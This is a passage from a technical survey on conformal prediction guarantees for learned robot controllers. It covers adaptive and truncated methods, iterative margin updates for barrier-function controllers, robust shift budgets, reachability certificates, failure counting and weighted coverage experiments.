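Gui and colleagues reach the optimal rate with what they call truncation, a modest change to split conformal prediction. Before each step, the method checks its running excess of misses. If another miss would break the upper limit, it outputs the set of all outcomes, and if another hit would break the lower limit, it outputs the empty set. Otherwise it outputs the usual split conformal set. The split conformal method still learns from every score, including those from steps where truncation replaced its set.

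ACI with steps proportional to t^(−(1−r)) satisfies the same constraint, but if the density of the scores is bounded above and away from zero, its cost is of order T^((1+r)/2), which is worse for every r between 0 and 1. Each new outcome moves ACI's radius, so the radius keeps fluctuating around the right value by an amount proportional to the square root of the step size. The table uses α = 0.1 and κ = 2.

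| Exponent r | Guaranteed coverage after 10,000 steps | Growth in cost when the run is 100 times longer, truncated split conformal | Same, ACI with decreasing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.4% | 10 times | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 88.0% | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 89.7% | 25 times | 50 times |

The simulations in the paper agree with these rates. Independent data are the easy case for a dynamical system, though, and truncation does poorly when the policy changes. Suppose the robot has driven 10,000 steps under its old policy with no excess misses, and now drives fast half the time. With r = 0.5 and κ = 2, truncation allows about 200 excess misses. The ordinary radius misses on about half the steps, so the robot drives around 500 steps at 50% coverage before the limit takes effect. After that, about four in five prediction sets are infinite. The radius starts to reflect fast driving only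 after about 1,250 steps, when fast transitions make up a tenth of all scores. ACI with γ = 0.005 needed 18 excess misses to adapt to the same shift.

Gui and colleagues prove that, on stable data, any method with a long-run guarantee as strict as constant-step ACI's must disagree with the ideal predictor on a fixed fraction of steps. ACI's fluctuations on such data are therefore not simply a flaw of the algorithm. They do not resolve how to keep the sets informative when the distribution drifts.

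### Forecasts several steps ahead

A controller that plans h steps ahead finds out only h steps later whether a forecast was right, and by then it has issued h − 1 newer forecasts with levels that do not reflect the result. Methods such as Bellman conformal inference, which Gui and colleagues describe as choosing intervals by dynamic programming over multi-step forecasts, address a separate issue, how wide the sets should be. A small change to ACI's proof accounts for the delay.

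Let the method update its level whenever a result arrives. When the level first drops below 0, every new set is infinite and cannot miss, but up to h − 1 earlier forecasts may still turn out to be misses. Each lowers the level by another γ(1 − α), so the level stays above −hγ instead of −γ. The same argument keeps it below 1 + hγ. The long-run bound, counted over the forecasts whose results have arrived, becomes

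|miss rate − α| ≤ [max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + hγ] / (γT)

With h = 50 and the usual settings, the delay raises the possible excess of misses from about 21 to 65. This increase is fixed, so it does not change the rate at which coverage approaches the target.

The delay has a larger effect in the short term. Starting from a level of 0.1, 72 forecasts in a row can miss before the first infinite set, compared with 23 without the delay. All 72 misses eventually count and lower the level to −0.224. The controller then gets infinite sets for nearly 500 steps, even if the model becomes accurate again long before they end.

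A 50-step forecast also needs a rule for what counts as a miss. If each horizon has its own copy of ACI, guaranteeing that all 50 steps are covered together 90% of the time requires a target miss rate of 0.002 for each copy. With γ = 0.005, one miss then makes that horizon's set infinite for about 300 steps. Scoring each forecast by its largest scaled error, as in the calibration on whole runs, requires only one copy, with a target of 0.1. Long-run coverage is then the fraction of forecasts whose sets contain the true state at all 50 steps.

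## Proofs for a controller that reacts to its own uncertainty estimate

The guarantee of adaptive conformal inference holds even if the controller uses the error bound to choose its actions, but it covers only long-run averages. A safety certificate needs a probability for a whole run, which is harder to prove because the bound influences the errors it has to cover. The bound determines how cautiously the controller acts, and therefore which states the system visits and how large the model's errors are there.

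### How an error bound enters a controller

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* studies this circular dependence for controllers that use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. The system runs in continuous time, so the model f̂ predicts the rate of change dx/dt. The score of a run is the largest error in the predicted rate between time 0 and time T. There is no random noise, and runs differ only in their starting states, which are drawn from a fixed distribution.

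With a perfect model, the controller could keep the system safe by never letting h fall faster than λh, where the engineer chooses the rate λ. The system could then approach the edge of the safe set only ever more slowly. To allow for model error, the controller adds a margin r:

predicted rate of change of h + λh ≥ r × ‖∇h‖

Here ‖∇h‖ is the steepness of h at the current state. An error of size r in dx/dt changes the rate of h by at most r × ‖∇h‖. If the error stays below r for the whole run, the true h never falls faster than λh, so the system stays safe. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the controller picks the one closest to the action of a nominal controller, which pursues the task and ignores safety.

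Setting r to the conformal radius computed from whole runs, the obvious choice, is circular. The rank proof then applies only if the calibration runs came from the same controller, but building that controller requires the r computed from those runs.

### A safe system made unsafe by its own error bound

The paper gives an example in which ignoring this problem is disastrous. The true system and the model are

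dx/dt = −(1 + x)u  and  dx/dt = u

A positive u lowers x, but the model predicts that it raises x. The size of the model's error is (2 + x)|u|, so stronger actions produce larger errors. The system is safe while x ≥ 0, so h(x) = x. Each run starts from an x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

**Calibration.** The calibration policy is the constant u = −u₀. Under it the state grows as x(t) = (1 + x(0))e^(u₀T) − 1 by time T, so every run is safe. The error is largest at the end of the run, where it equals

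u₀ × [1 + (1 + x(0)) × e^(u₀T)]

The score increases with x(0), so its 1 − α quantile is the score of the run that starts at x(0) = 1 − α. The bound is r = u₀ × [1 + (2 − α) × e^(u₀T)]. With the paper's values of u₀ = 0.3, T = 2 and α = 0.1, the scores lie between 0.85 and 1.39, and r is 1.34.

The barrier condition becomes u + λx ≥ r. With the old policy as the nominal controller, the new controller is u = max{−u₀, r − λx}. For λ = 0.5 and x between 0 and 1, r − λx is at least 0.84, so the barrier condition overrides the safe action throughout this range and reverses its sign.

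At the start of a run, the error is (2 + x)(r − λx), which is at least 2(r − λ). This exceeds r whenever λ < r/2, which holds here because λ is 0.5 and r/2 is 0.67. The largest error in every run is about 2.7, twice the bound r, so coverage falls from 90% to zero.

While x is between 0 and 1, the state moves at dx/dt = −(1 + x)(r − λx), which is below −(r − λ) = −0.84. Every run therefore reaches zero within 1.2 time units, enters the unsafe region, and is still there at T = 2. In general, every run becomes unsafe if T(r − λ) ≥ 1.

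Doubling r would not help, because 2(r − λ) > r for every margin r above 2λ. A larger margin requires a stronger action, which produces an even larger error.

The example is contrived, since anybody who looked at the calibration runs would notice that x was rising while the model predicted a fall. The safe set is also unbounded, which the paper's safety theorem does not allow, although this plays no part in the failure. But a model's error can grow with the action without such a gross fault. In the paper's simulated maze, the radius from the first calibration covered only 67% of later runs instead of 90%, although none left the safe set.

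### Raising the threshold to cover a stated budget

In robust conformal prediction, the user sets a limit on how large the shift could be, and the method enlarges the radius until coverage holds under every shift within that limit. It does not try to correct for the shift that actually occurs.

In the adversarial version, the budget M limits how much the shift can increase each data point's score. The name comes from settings where an adversary may alter each data point by a limited amount. If a point's original score is s and its shifted score is s̃, then s̃ ≤ s + M. Whenever s is at most q, s̃ is at most q + M, so a radius of q + M covers the shifted score at least as often as q covered the original one.

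The repairs below use a calibration-conditional form of this result. It takes q from a stricter level than α, namely

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

and the guarantee then holds with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration set. For α = 0.1, 95% confidence and 200 runs, q is the 198th smallest score. With fewer than 150 runs ᾱ is not positive and the method fails. For α = 0.01 the minimum is almost 15,000 runs.

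The other version limits how far the distribution of scores can move, without tracking individual points. Let P be the calibration distribution, Q the new one and φ a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The f-divergence between them is the average of φ(dQ/dP) under P, where dQ/dP is the likelihood ratio. The budget ρ is an upper limit on this divergence. The function φ(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, and φ(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

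Suppose a radius has coverage p under P and p′ under Q. Reducing each outcome to a hit or a miss cannot increase the divergence, so

p × φ(p′/p) + (1 − p) × φ((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ

The smallest p′ that satisfies this inequality is the worst-case coverage. The user finds the p whose worst case is 1 − α and runs the ordinary conformal procedure at that level. Because the worst case is convex in p, averaging over calibration sets does not weaken the guarantee. For total variation, the worst case is p − ρ. For a 90% target, the nominal level must be 93.7% with a KL budget of 0.01 and 98.3% with a budget of 0.1.

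Larger budgets quickly become impractical. When the warehouse robot switches from driving fast 5% of the time to half the time, the KL divergence is 0.83. Even if the engineer knows this exactly, the nominal level is about 99.999%, which requires around 100,000 scores for a finite radius. The 99% quantile would have been enough for the actual shift, but the method has to cover every shift of the same size, including one that puts all the moved probability on the largest errors. With a total variation budget, the distance of 0.45 exceeds α, so the radius is infinite.

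*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* argues that verification and control methods with divergence budgets require exact knowledge of the set of possible distributions. For a new controller, that means knowing how its runs will be distributed before it has run. The adversarial version instead requires knowing how much the error in a run could grow if the same run took place under a slightly different controller, which an engineer can at least try to derive from physics.

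### Recalibrating in episodes

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, used this idea for a vehicle among pedestrians who react to it. The later paper, by largely the same group, applies it to learned dynamics models. Each episode has three steps:

1. Run the current controller, which has margin r, from n fresh starting states, and compute the conformal radius q of the scores.
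2. For each candidate margin r′, bound how much the score could grow if the controller switched from r to r′. Call this bound M(r′).
3. Find the smallest r′ that is at least q + M(r′), and deploy the controller with that margin.

We can justify the third step by imagining that both controllers start from the same state. Their scores then differ by at most M(r′), so the adversarial result applies. The next episode uses new starting states, but these come from the same distribution, so its scores have the same distribution as the imagined ones. With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration runs, a run of the new controller therefore has all its errors below r′ with probability at least 1 − α, and the barrier argument shows that such a run is safe. For the vehicle, the imagined pair of runs must also share the pedestrians' random intentions.

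The growth bound comes from an argument about how fast two runs can separate. Let D be the largest difference between the two controllers' actions at any state in the region the system can reach. If g is the distance between the two runs, then

dg/dt ≤ Λg + L_u × D, with Λ = L_x + L_u × L_π

Here L_x and L_u limit how sharply the true dynamics change with the state and the action, and L_π limits how sharply the controller's action changes with the state. By time T, the distance is at most L_u × D × (e^(ΛT) − 1)/Λ. If the model's error also changes at limited rates, E_x with the state and E_u with the action, the score changes by at most S × D, where

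S = E_u + (E_x + E_u × L_π) × L_u × (e^(ΛT) − 1)/Λ

The implicit rule in step 3 uses M(r′) = S × D directly. D depends on r′, but r′ is a single number, so we can search numerically for the smallest value that works. Checking each candidate requires computing the new controller's actions throughout the region, which can be slow. For this reason, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues did not use the implicit rule in their quadcopter simulation.

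The explicit rule needs one more assumption, that the controller's action changes by at most L_U for each unit of change in the margin. Then M(r′) is at most κ|r′ − r|, where κ = S × L_U. For κ < 1, the smallest solution is

r′ = r − (r − q)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and r′ = r + (q − r)/(1 − κ) if q > r

Suppose the margin is 5 and κ = 0.25. If the new radius is 3, the margin falls only to 3.4. If the new radius is 6, the margin rises to 6.33. With κ = 0.8, a new radius of 6 would raise the margin to 10, because most of each increase covers the extra error that the increase itself might cause. If κ is 1 or more, increasing a margin that is too small can never make it large enough.

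The counterexample is such a case. At x = 0 the new controller's action is r, the calibration policy's action is −u₀, and the error changes by two units for each unit of action. The implicit rule therefore requires r ≥ q + 2(r + u₀), which no positive r satisfies, so the method correctly returns no margin.

### When the margins settle

Let r* be a margin that equals the 1 − α quantile of the scores it causes. Write e for the current distance between r and r*, and η for the difference between q and the true quantile under the current controller. The next distance e′ satisfies

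e′ ≤ (2κe + |η|)/(1 − κ) if the margin grows, and e′ ≤ (2κe + |η|)/(1 + κ) if it shrinks

One κe term arises because the true quantile moves with the margin, and the other comes from the allowance M. The distance between the margin and r* is certain to shrink over the episodes, up to the estimation error, if 2κ/(1 − κ) < 1, which means κ < 1/3. If |η| never exceeds C, the margin ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*. For κ = 0.3 this bound is 10C, which is loose.

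The stricter condition is needed only when the margin grows. If the first margin is too large and every update shrinks it, any κ below 1 is enough. This probably explains why the margin settled in the paper's pendulum simulation with κ = 0.8, where it fell from 2.0 to about 0.53. Once the margin stops changing, the controller does too, so M is zero and the method requires nothing beyond ordinary calibration.

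The safety guarantee does not depend on convergence, but it holds for each update separately and does not automatically hold for all of them together. With δ = 0.05 in each of 20 episodes, the failure probabilities add up to 1, so there is no joint guarantee. Joint confidence of 95% needs δ = 0.0025 per episode and at least 300 runs in each. Those runs happen on the real system, and with α = 0.1 the theorem allows about one in ten to break the error bound.

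Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also require the first controller to be safe, and suggest starting with a radius large enough for any permitted policy. This is reasonable for pedestrians, because their walking speed limits how far they can stray from a prediction, but a learned model's error has no such limit. The later paper drops the requirement, which leaves the first episode's runs unprotected.

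### How hard the sensitivity is to know

The constant S is the main quantity an engineer must know in advance, and its formula is extremely pessimistic. In the maze simulation, the nominal controller steers towards the goal at a speed of 0.6 times the remaining distance, so Λ is at least 0.6. Over the 12-second horizon, the bound on the separation between two runs is more than 2,200 times D. But in open space this controller pulls runs together, and their true separation can't exceed D/0.6, or about 1.7 times D. The formula uses only the size of the controller's response and ignores that the response is stabilising.

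The paper sets κ = 0.3 in this simulation. Near an obstacle, the action changes one for one with the margin, so the worst-case formula gives 0.3 only if the model's error changes by at most about 0.0002 per unit of action. But the simulated disturbance rotates the action by up to 32 degrees near an obstacle, which makes the error roughly half the size of the action, so the formula would put κ in the hundreds. The true κ may well be closer to 0.3, but the worst-case proof cannot justify that value.

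The paper also allows the engineer to estimate S from data, adding the chance that the estimate is too low to δ. But the steepest change in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum, and never larger, so a safe estimate needs an assumption about what happens between the sampled points. Some systems have no finite S. For example, if the warehouse robot's error jumps from 1 cm to 5 cm at the edge of the rough floor, a tiny change in the controller can take a run across that edge.

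The proof also assumes that runs under every permitted margin stay inside one bounded region where all these limits hold. The engineer must therefore know roughly where the system can go before proving that it stays safe.

### Limiting how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses no physical constants. It uses data from a safe policy π₀ to decide how much of a new policy π, optimised for performance, to allow. The method controls an average loss instead of a model's error, and the user sets the largest acceptable average, α. For example, the loss could be 1 if an action breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise.

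The method caps the likelihood ratio between the policies. For a cap c, the deployed policy chooses action a in situation x with probability proportional to

min{π(a|x), c × π₀(a|x)}

A very small cap gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

Suppose the warehouse robot chooses once per trip whether to drive fast. The safe policy drives fast on 5% of trips and the new policy on 50%. If fast trips break a constraint 40% of the time and slow trips 2%, the average loss is 3.9% under the safe policy and 21% under the new one. With α = 0.1 and unlimited data, the best cap is about 2.7, and the robot drives fast on 21% of trips. To implement this capped policy, the software draws a choice from the new policy, always accepts a slow choice, accepts a fast one with 27% probability, and draws again after a rejection.

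With limited data, the method weights the old losses by their likelihood ratios, as in weighted conformal prediction, and checks whether

(weighted average of the old losses) + (largest possible share of the new point) × B ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss and the shares of all the points add up to 1. It tries caps from the smallest upwards and stops before the first one that fails. With 99 old trips whose losses match their averages, the robot would drive fast on about 14% of trips. The search starts at the safe end because the average loss does not always rise steadily with the cap, so a large cap can pass the test by luck after smaller ones have failed.

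Choosing the cap from the data brings back the circle, because the deployed policy then depends on the losses that justify it. Prinster and colleagues handle this by measuring how much the choice depends on any one data point. Let ε bound the average relative change in the cap when one data point replaces another. If the safe policy's true average loss is at most α and a valid cap always exists, then

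average loss ≤ α + max{α, B − α} × ε

With B = 1 and α = 0.1, a cap that changes by 5% on average gives a bound of 14.5% instead of 10%. The theorem takes ε as given, so the user has to find it another way. It also assumes exact weights. Over several rounds, the exact weights come from the formula for arbitrary joint distributions and take too much computation, so the implementation treats all past policies as a single mixture and takes the largest weight from a sample. The proof does not cover these approximations.

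In the experiments, the method kept constraint violations at the chosen level when selecting training data for regression models, and sometimes reduced the models' test error. In a synthetic version of protein design, it limited how often a small language model proposed infeasible sequences; without it, more than 80% were infeasible. A related procedure controlled the share of false claims in medical question answering. None of the tasks involved controlling a moving system.

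The method needs the probabilities of the two policies, which are much easier to obtain than S because they are in the engineer's own software. But the theorem assumes that the policy does not change the distribution of situations, and in a dynamical system each action changes the next state. One solution is to treat the starting state as the situation and a whole sequence of commands, fixed before the run, as the action. The software can then reject a sequence before the robot moves, and the cap applies to the ratio for the whole sequence. A controller that responds to what it observes would have to cap each step separately, and the ratios would again multiply over the run.

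The method relies on likelihood ratios, so it also cannot be used with deterministic controllers, such as the one with the barrier condition, unless the engineer adds noise to them. The episodic method works with these controllers without added noise.

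## Proofs that turn coverage into a safety certificate

A barrier condition can turn a bound on the model's errors into a safety certificate. A more general method is to use a verifier, a program that proves a statement about everything a model can do within stated limits. The certificate then depends on a statistical claim about the errors and a mathematical claim about the model.

### The chain of reasoning

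Write the true system as the learned model plus its error:

xₜ₊₁ = f̂(xₜ, aₜ) + eₜ

The error eₜ includes both the model's mistake and the random noise. The argument for a run of K steps is:

1. With probability at least 1 − α, every error in the run has size at most r.
2. From every permitted starting state, the model under the chosen policy stays in the safe set for K steps, whatever disturbances of size up to r act on it. The verifier proves this.
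3. The true run is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − α.

The conclusion follows because the sequence of true errors is one of the disturbance sequences that the verifier considered. The errors may be correlated or depend on the state, since the proof allows for the worst sequence. A run with one large error may still be safe, so the true probability of safety can be much higher than 1 − α.

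The first premise needs trajectory-wise coverage, under the policy that the engineer will deploy and for starting states drawn as in calibration.

If calibration uses one-step errors, the verifier must still work out how they accumulate. If the model multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step and r is 1 cm, disturbances can never move the state by more than 10 cm. If it multiplies by 1.1, they can move it by 57 cm after 20 steps and by more than a kilometre after 100. An engineer can instead calibrate on the errors in forecasts of the whole run from its starting state. These errors include the accumulation that occurred, which is usually much smaller than the worst case.

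### Three routes to 100 steps

Suppose the robot needs a 99% certificate for runs of 100 steps.

Over a 100-step run, 99% coverage at each step can't guarantee that any runs will be free of misses, because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities, and 100 × 1% is 100%. With the same coverage at each step, the share of runs with no misses would be about 37% if misses were independent, 99% if they all fell in the same runs, and 0% if every run had exactly one.

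The union bound does work with a miscoverage of 0.01% per step, which adds up to 1% over 100 steps. A finite radius then requires at least 9,999 calibration runs. With exactly 9,999, the radius at each step is the largest error at that step across the runs.

If each run gets one score, its largest error, then 99 runs are enough for the same 1%, and the radius is the largest of the 99 scores. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over possible calibration sets, and the set actually drawn has a 37% chance of giving a failure probability above 1%. With 299 runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 1%.

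### Conformal reachability

Ma and colleagues build a certificate of this kind for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their model is a neural network. Applied repeatedly together with the policy, it turns a known starting state into a forecast for every step up to K. The certification of a finished policy has four parts:

1. Run the policy 1,000 times and compute a radius for the forecast error at each step, with a miscoverage of 0.1 for the whole run.
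2. Draw 2,000 new starting states and compute the forecasts from each.
3. Count a starting state as passing if none of its K balls touches the unsafe region.
4. Convert the share that pass into a lower bound on the probability of a safe run.

If the radii come from step-by-step bounds, 1,000 runs give finite ones only for horizons up to 100 steps.

The third part is simple when the safety limits apply to each coordinate separately, such as a maximum tilt angle, because the program can check one coordinate at a time. For more complicated conditions, the paper points to neural-network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which bound a network's output over a whole set of inputs.

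If v is the share of the N starting states that pass, the paper's bound is

P(safe run) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

The square root accounts for sampling error in the starting states, and δ is the probability that this allowance is too small. With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.03. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.83, so no policy in the experiments could receive a higher certificate. Setting α to 0.01 would raise the maximum to about 0.91, but it would also enlarge the radii, so fewer starting states might pass.

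The theorem behind the formula assumes the errors stay within their bounds with probability 1 − α from every fixed starting state. Conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. Suppose 30% of starting states pass, and the 10% of runs with excessive errors all begin from those states. The certificate then covers only 20% of runs, not the 27% given by 0.3 × 0.9.

Subtracting instead of multiplying repairs the certificate. A run is safe if its starting state passes and its errors stay within bounds, and the probability of both is at least the share of starting states that pass minus α. The factor 1 − δ is unnecessary because the engineer can state the confidence separately. If all 2,000 starting states pass, the corrected certificate is 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87, with 95% confidence in the sample of starting states. Requiring 95% confidence in the calibration set as well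 lowers the certificate by about two more percentage points. The corrected figure is lower than the paper's only when fewer than about 70% of the starting states pass, so the mistake matters little for the policies with the strongest results.

The experiments cover seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a car in its lane and flying drones past obstacles. On the cart, the method certified safety with high probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the five other training methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second). Two of those methods matched the certified horizons on the drones, but only because their drones had learned to barely move and earned almost no reward. On some tasks other methods earned more reward but were much less safe.

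This comparison favours a method that trains for the certificate. Its training objective rewards small error bounds and a verified safety margin, and training lengthens the horizon by one step whenever the current horizon passes. The method also penalises the dynamics model more for errors in the coordinates that the safety limits involve, which improved verified safety in the paper's ablation tests. The rivals had no such objective, and a policy can be safe but hard to certify, so the paper also measured how often each policy broke the limits over much longer runs. Its own method's policies broke them very rarely, and no more often than the best rival's.

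### Counting failures in fresh runs

The engineer can also certify a policy by running it and counting the failures. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) does this for a simulated car that must overtake a slower one while another vehicle approaches. A simple controller drives forward and ignores the other vehicles. When a learned estimate of future safety falls too low, a second policy, trained to avoid collisions, takes over.

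In the first phase of the method, conformal prediction supplies a safety margin for the learned estimate, which makes the car switch policies earlier. The paper notes that the car then visits different states, so the calibration data no longer match the states it visits. The second phase avoids this problem by freezing the whole switching policy, running it from N fresh starting states and counting the failures, k. According to the paper, the probability of a safe run then follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution.

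In the derivation, each run's score is minus its smallest safety margin, so safe runs have negative scores. With α = (k + 1)/(N + 1), the conformal threshold is the (N − k)-th smallest score, which is the largest negative one. Any new run with a score at or below this threshold is safe, and the calibration-conditional coverage at that rank follows the stated Beta distribution.

Strictly, this reasoning needs k to be fixed before the runs, but k is only known afterwards. The safe fraction of a frozen policy is also a fixed number, so it has no distribution in the usual sense. The resulting figures are still right because the 5% quantile of Beta(N − k, k + 1) is exactly Clopper and Pearson's 1934 95% lower confidence limit for a proportion, which is valid whatever k turns out to be.

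If none of N independent runs fails, the 95% lower confidence limit on the probability of safety is the p that satisfies pᴺ = 0.05. Certifying 99% safety at 95% confidence therefore takes 299 runs without a failure, 99.9% takes 2,995, and 99.99% takes about 30,000. If one run fails, certifying 99.9% takes about 4,740 runs.

The trials in the paper show why the second phase is necessary. At one setting of the conformal margin, five separately trained safety filters failed in 2% to 22% of 50 trials, compared with 46% for the simple controller alone. The filter with the largest margin failed most often, and the one with the smallest margin failed least often. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a large margin gives control to the collision-avoiding policy in states it rarely encountered in training.

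Combining all five filters gave two failures in 50 trials, which certifies about 88% safety at 95% confidence. The best single filter failed once, which would certify about 91%. But an engineer who used these trials to pick that filter needs fresh runs to certify it, because the same data can't be used for both.

### When a model adds anything

If the runs come from the final policy, a model-based certificate can never certify a higher probability of safety than a direct count of failures in those runs. Suppose an engineer has n such runs, takes the (n − k)-th smallest score as the radius r, and verifies the model at that radius from every starting state. Then every run with a score up to r was safe, so at most k runs failed. Coverage at that rank follows Beta(n − k, k + 1), the same distribution used for a direct count with k failures. The direct count therefore certifies at least as high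 a probability, without a model or verifier.

If none of the 1,000 calibration runs in a conformal reachability experiment had failed, those runs alone would be enough to certify 99.7% safety at 95% confidence, compared with the ceiling of 83%. Using the model does not protect the hardware either, because the calibration runs already expose the robot to the dangers of the new policy.

A model is useful when its error bound holds in states where nobody has run the policy. The state stays inside the region the verifier computed until an error exceeds r, so only errors inside that region matter. If physical limits or a smoothness assumption bound the error throughout that region, a verifier can check thousands of policies without moving the robot. The certificate then depends on that bound being correct.

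The error bound also helps when the safe set changes. For a fixed policy that does not react to obstacles, one bound holds for every possible obstacle layout, including layouts chosen after seeing the data. Engineers can also check recorded runs against new layouts, but they must split the permitted 5% chance of error among all the layouts they try. With 1,000 candidate layouts, certifying 99.9% safety takes about 9,900 failure-free runs, compared with 2,995 for one layout. This increase is modest, so the error bound's advantage matters mainly when the number of candidates is very large or unlimited.

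A third use is in design, where a verifier can show which starting states lack a proof so that the robot can refuse to start from them. Training can also use the size of the error bounds as a signal, as Ma and colleagues do. Fresh runs of the finished system, including its refusals, then provide the stronger certificate.

### No free coverage at the current state

All these probabilities are averages over starting states. For a robot starting from a particular spot, 90% coverage at that spot would be more useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues present a theorem showing that no method can usefully guarantee this without further assumptions. If a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at the current input for every possible data distribution, then whenever the inputs are continuously distributed, its prediction set at any input is infinitely large with probability at least 1 − α.

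The proof compares the real system with an almost identical one. Suppose a robot calibrates on 1,000 independent transitions. For any state x and any outcome y, such as a next state 100 metres away, we can alter the system so that one transition in a million starts exactly at x and ends at y, and the rest are as before.

The chance that 1,000 calibration transitions include an altered one is at most 0.1%, so the data almost always look the same in both systems. In the altered system, a robot at x always ends at y, so a 90% guarantee requires the prediction set at x to contain y at least 90% of the time. In the real system, the set must then contain y at least 89.9% of the time. Making the alteration rarer closes this gap, and the argument works for every y, so the set must contain each possible outcome with probability at least 90%.

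The useless rule that outputs either everything or nothing already has this property, so the guarantee is worth no more than that rule. The theorem also applies when the real system is smooth and well behaved, because the guarantee must also hold for the altered system.

An engineer can get coverage within each region by fixing the regions in advance and calculating a separate radius for each from its own scores. The rank proof then holds inside each region. This takes more data, because at a miscoverage of 1% every region needs at least 99 scores, so 100 equally common regions need almost 10,000. The regions do not have to be fixed in advance if the engineer needs coverage only in every region that contains at least, say, 5% of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction at a miscoverage of 0.05α is then enough, because even if all the misses fell in one such region, they would be at most a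 fraction α of its points. For α = 0.01, this takes 1,999 scores. The textbook calls this solution trivial, since it widens every prediction set equally and does not adapt to difficult regions.

A smoothness assumption keeps the regional guarantee valid when the policy changes. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, consider a vehicle with known dynamics near a pedestrian whose reactions a network predicts. They assume that the distribution of the prediction error changes by at most L in total variation per unit change in the input. Within a region of diameter Δ, the old and new policies may visit different inputs, but their error distributions differ by at most LΔ. Raising the nominal coverage from 1 − α to 1 − α + LΔ compensates for this difference.

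The method requires LΔ < α, so the regions have to be small. If L is 0.5 per metre, they must be less than 20 cm across for a 90% guarantee and less than 2 mm across for a 99.9% guarantee. The input also includes the vehicle's planned controls, so the number of regions grows very quickly with the planning horizon. Wang and colleagues recognise that the assumption can fail where a pedestrian switches abruptly from yielding to crossing, which is also where a safety certificate matters most. Their guarantee covers each time step separately, so certifying a whole run still requires the union bound.

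### Matching the guarantees to the certificate

A safety certificate must cover a whole run of a stated length under the deployed policy, with a stated confidence and a failure probability low enough for the application. The four kinds of repair differ in which of these requirements they meet.

Adaptive conformal inference gives no probability for the next run. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) reject it for this reason in *When Environments Shift*, their paper on planning among moving agents.

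Adaptive conformal inference can still limit the total number of unsafe runs if the engineer treats each whole run as one step of the update. With a target of 1% and a step size γ of 0.005, at most 102 of the first 10,000 runs can be misses, meaning runs with an error outside the bound, even if the policy changes after every run. If the robot moves only when a verifier approves the run at the current radius, at most 102 runs can be unsafe. Without approval, it stays parked, and the parked run does not count as a miss. Three misses in a row at the start would keep it parked for the next 97 runs. An operator with a large fleet might accept this limit, but it doesn't bound the risk of the next trip, which a passenger would want to know.

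Robust methods depend on a budget that someone must justify. Rahaman and colleagues draw their calibration runs from a generative model that takes an observable condition, such as traffic density, as input. They can generate an almost unlimited number of runs this way, but the budget has to cover the difference between generated and real runs, which can only be measured using real runs.

The last column of the table shows what a failure probability of 0.1% would require. The weighted row uses the earlier example of 20-step runs with two actions per step. The mixing row is based on stretches of 100 steps and the earlier dependence bound of 5 × 0.9^τ.

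| Guarantee | Whole run of a stated length | New policy | Confidence in the calibration set drawn | Failure probability of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, whole runs | Yes | Yes, if both policies randomise and the action probabilities are known | No, average only | About 127 million old runs for a radius known in advance |
| Mixing, one long run | Yes, averaged over the states the robot normally visits | No | Yes, with a larger penalty | More than 330,000 steps, because the penalty alone is 0.1% at that length |
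| Adaptive | No, only a limit on the number of misses | Yes, any policy | Not needed, since the limit holds for every sequence | One miss makes the sets infinite for about 800 steps if γ = 0.005 |
| Robust, limit on the growth of each score | Yes | Yes, if the engineer can bound the growth in error | Yes | About 1.5 million runs at 95% confidence |
| Robust, total variation budget | Yes | Yes, within the budget | No, average only | A budget below 0.001, and at least 999 runs |
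| Fresh runs of the final policy | Yes | No, repeat after every change | Yes | 2,995 runs without a failure at 95% confidence |

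## Coverage measured on simulated shifts and recorded sequences

A coverage theorem gives only a lower limit on coverage. Experiments measure how far actual coverage exceeds that limit, how large the prediction sets are, and what happens when an assumption fails. In some experiments, researchers create the shift or the correlation, so they know the right weights or how long the correlation lasts and can check a theorem where its assumptions hold. In others, they replay a recorded sequence that changed for reasons outside their control. Those changes are real, but there is only one history and the true weights are unknown.

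### Wind-tunnel data with an artificial shift

Tibshirani and colleagues created the shift in their aerofoil data by resampling. Each measurement has five inputs, among them the frequency of the sound, the angle of the aerofoil and the thickness of the slowed layer of air on one side of it. The output is the sound level. Each trial kept about 750 measurements for testing, and the researchers drew a shifted test set from them, with probabilities proportional to

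w(x) = exp(−x₁ + x₅)

where x₁ is the logarithm of the frequency and x₅ the logarithm of the thickness. This makes low frequencies and thick layers more common and leaves the relation between inputs and sound level alone. Because the researchers chose w, they knew the true weights. The target was 90%.

| Test points | Method | Average coverage over 5,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unweighted | 90.2% |
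| Shifted | Unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weights from logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Weights from a random forest | 91.0% |

Without weights, the miss rate under the shift was 78% higher than the nominal rate. Interval length could not be used to detect the extra misses, because the radius depends only on the calibration data and so was the same for ordinary and shifted test points.

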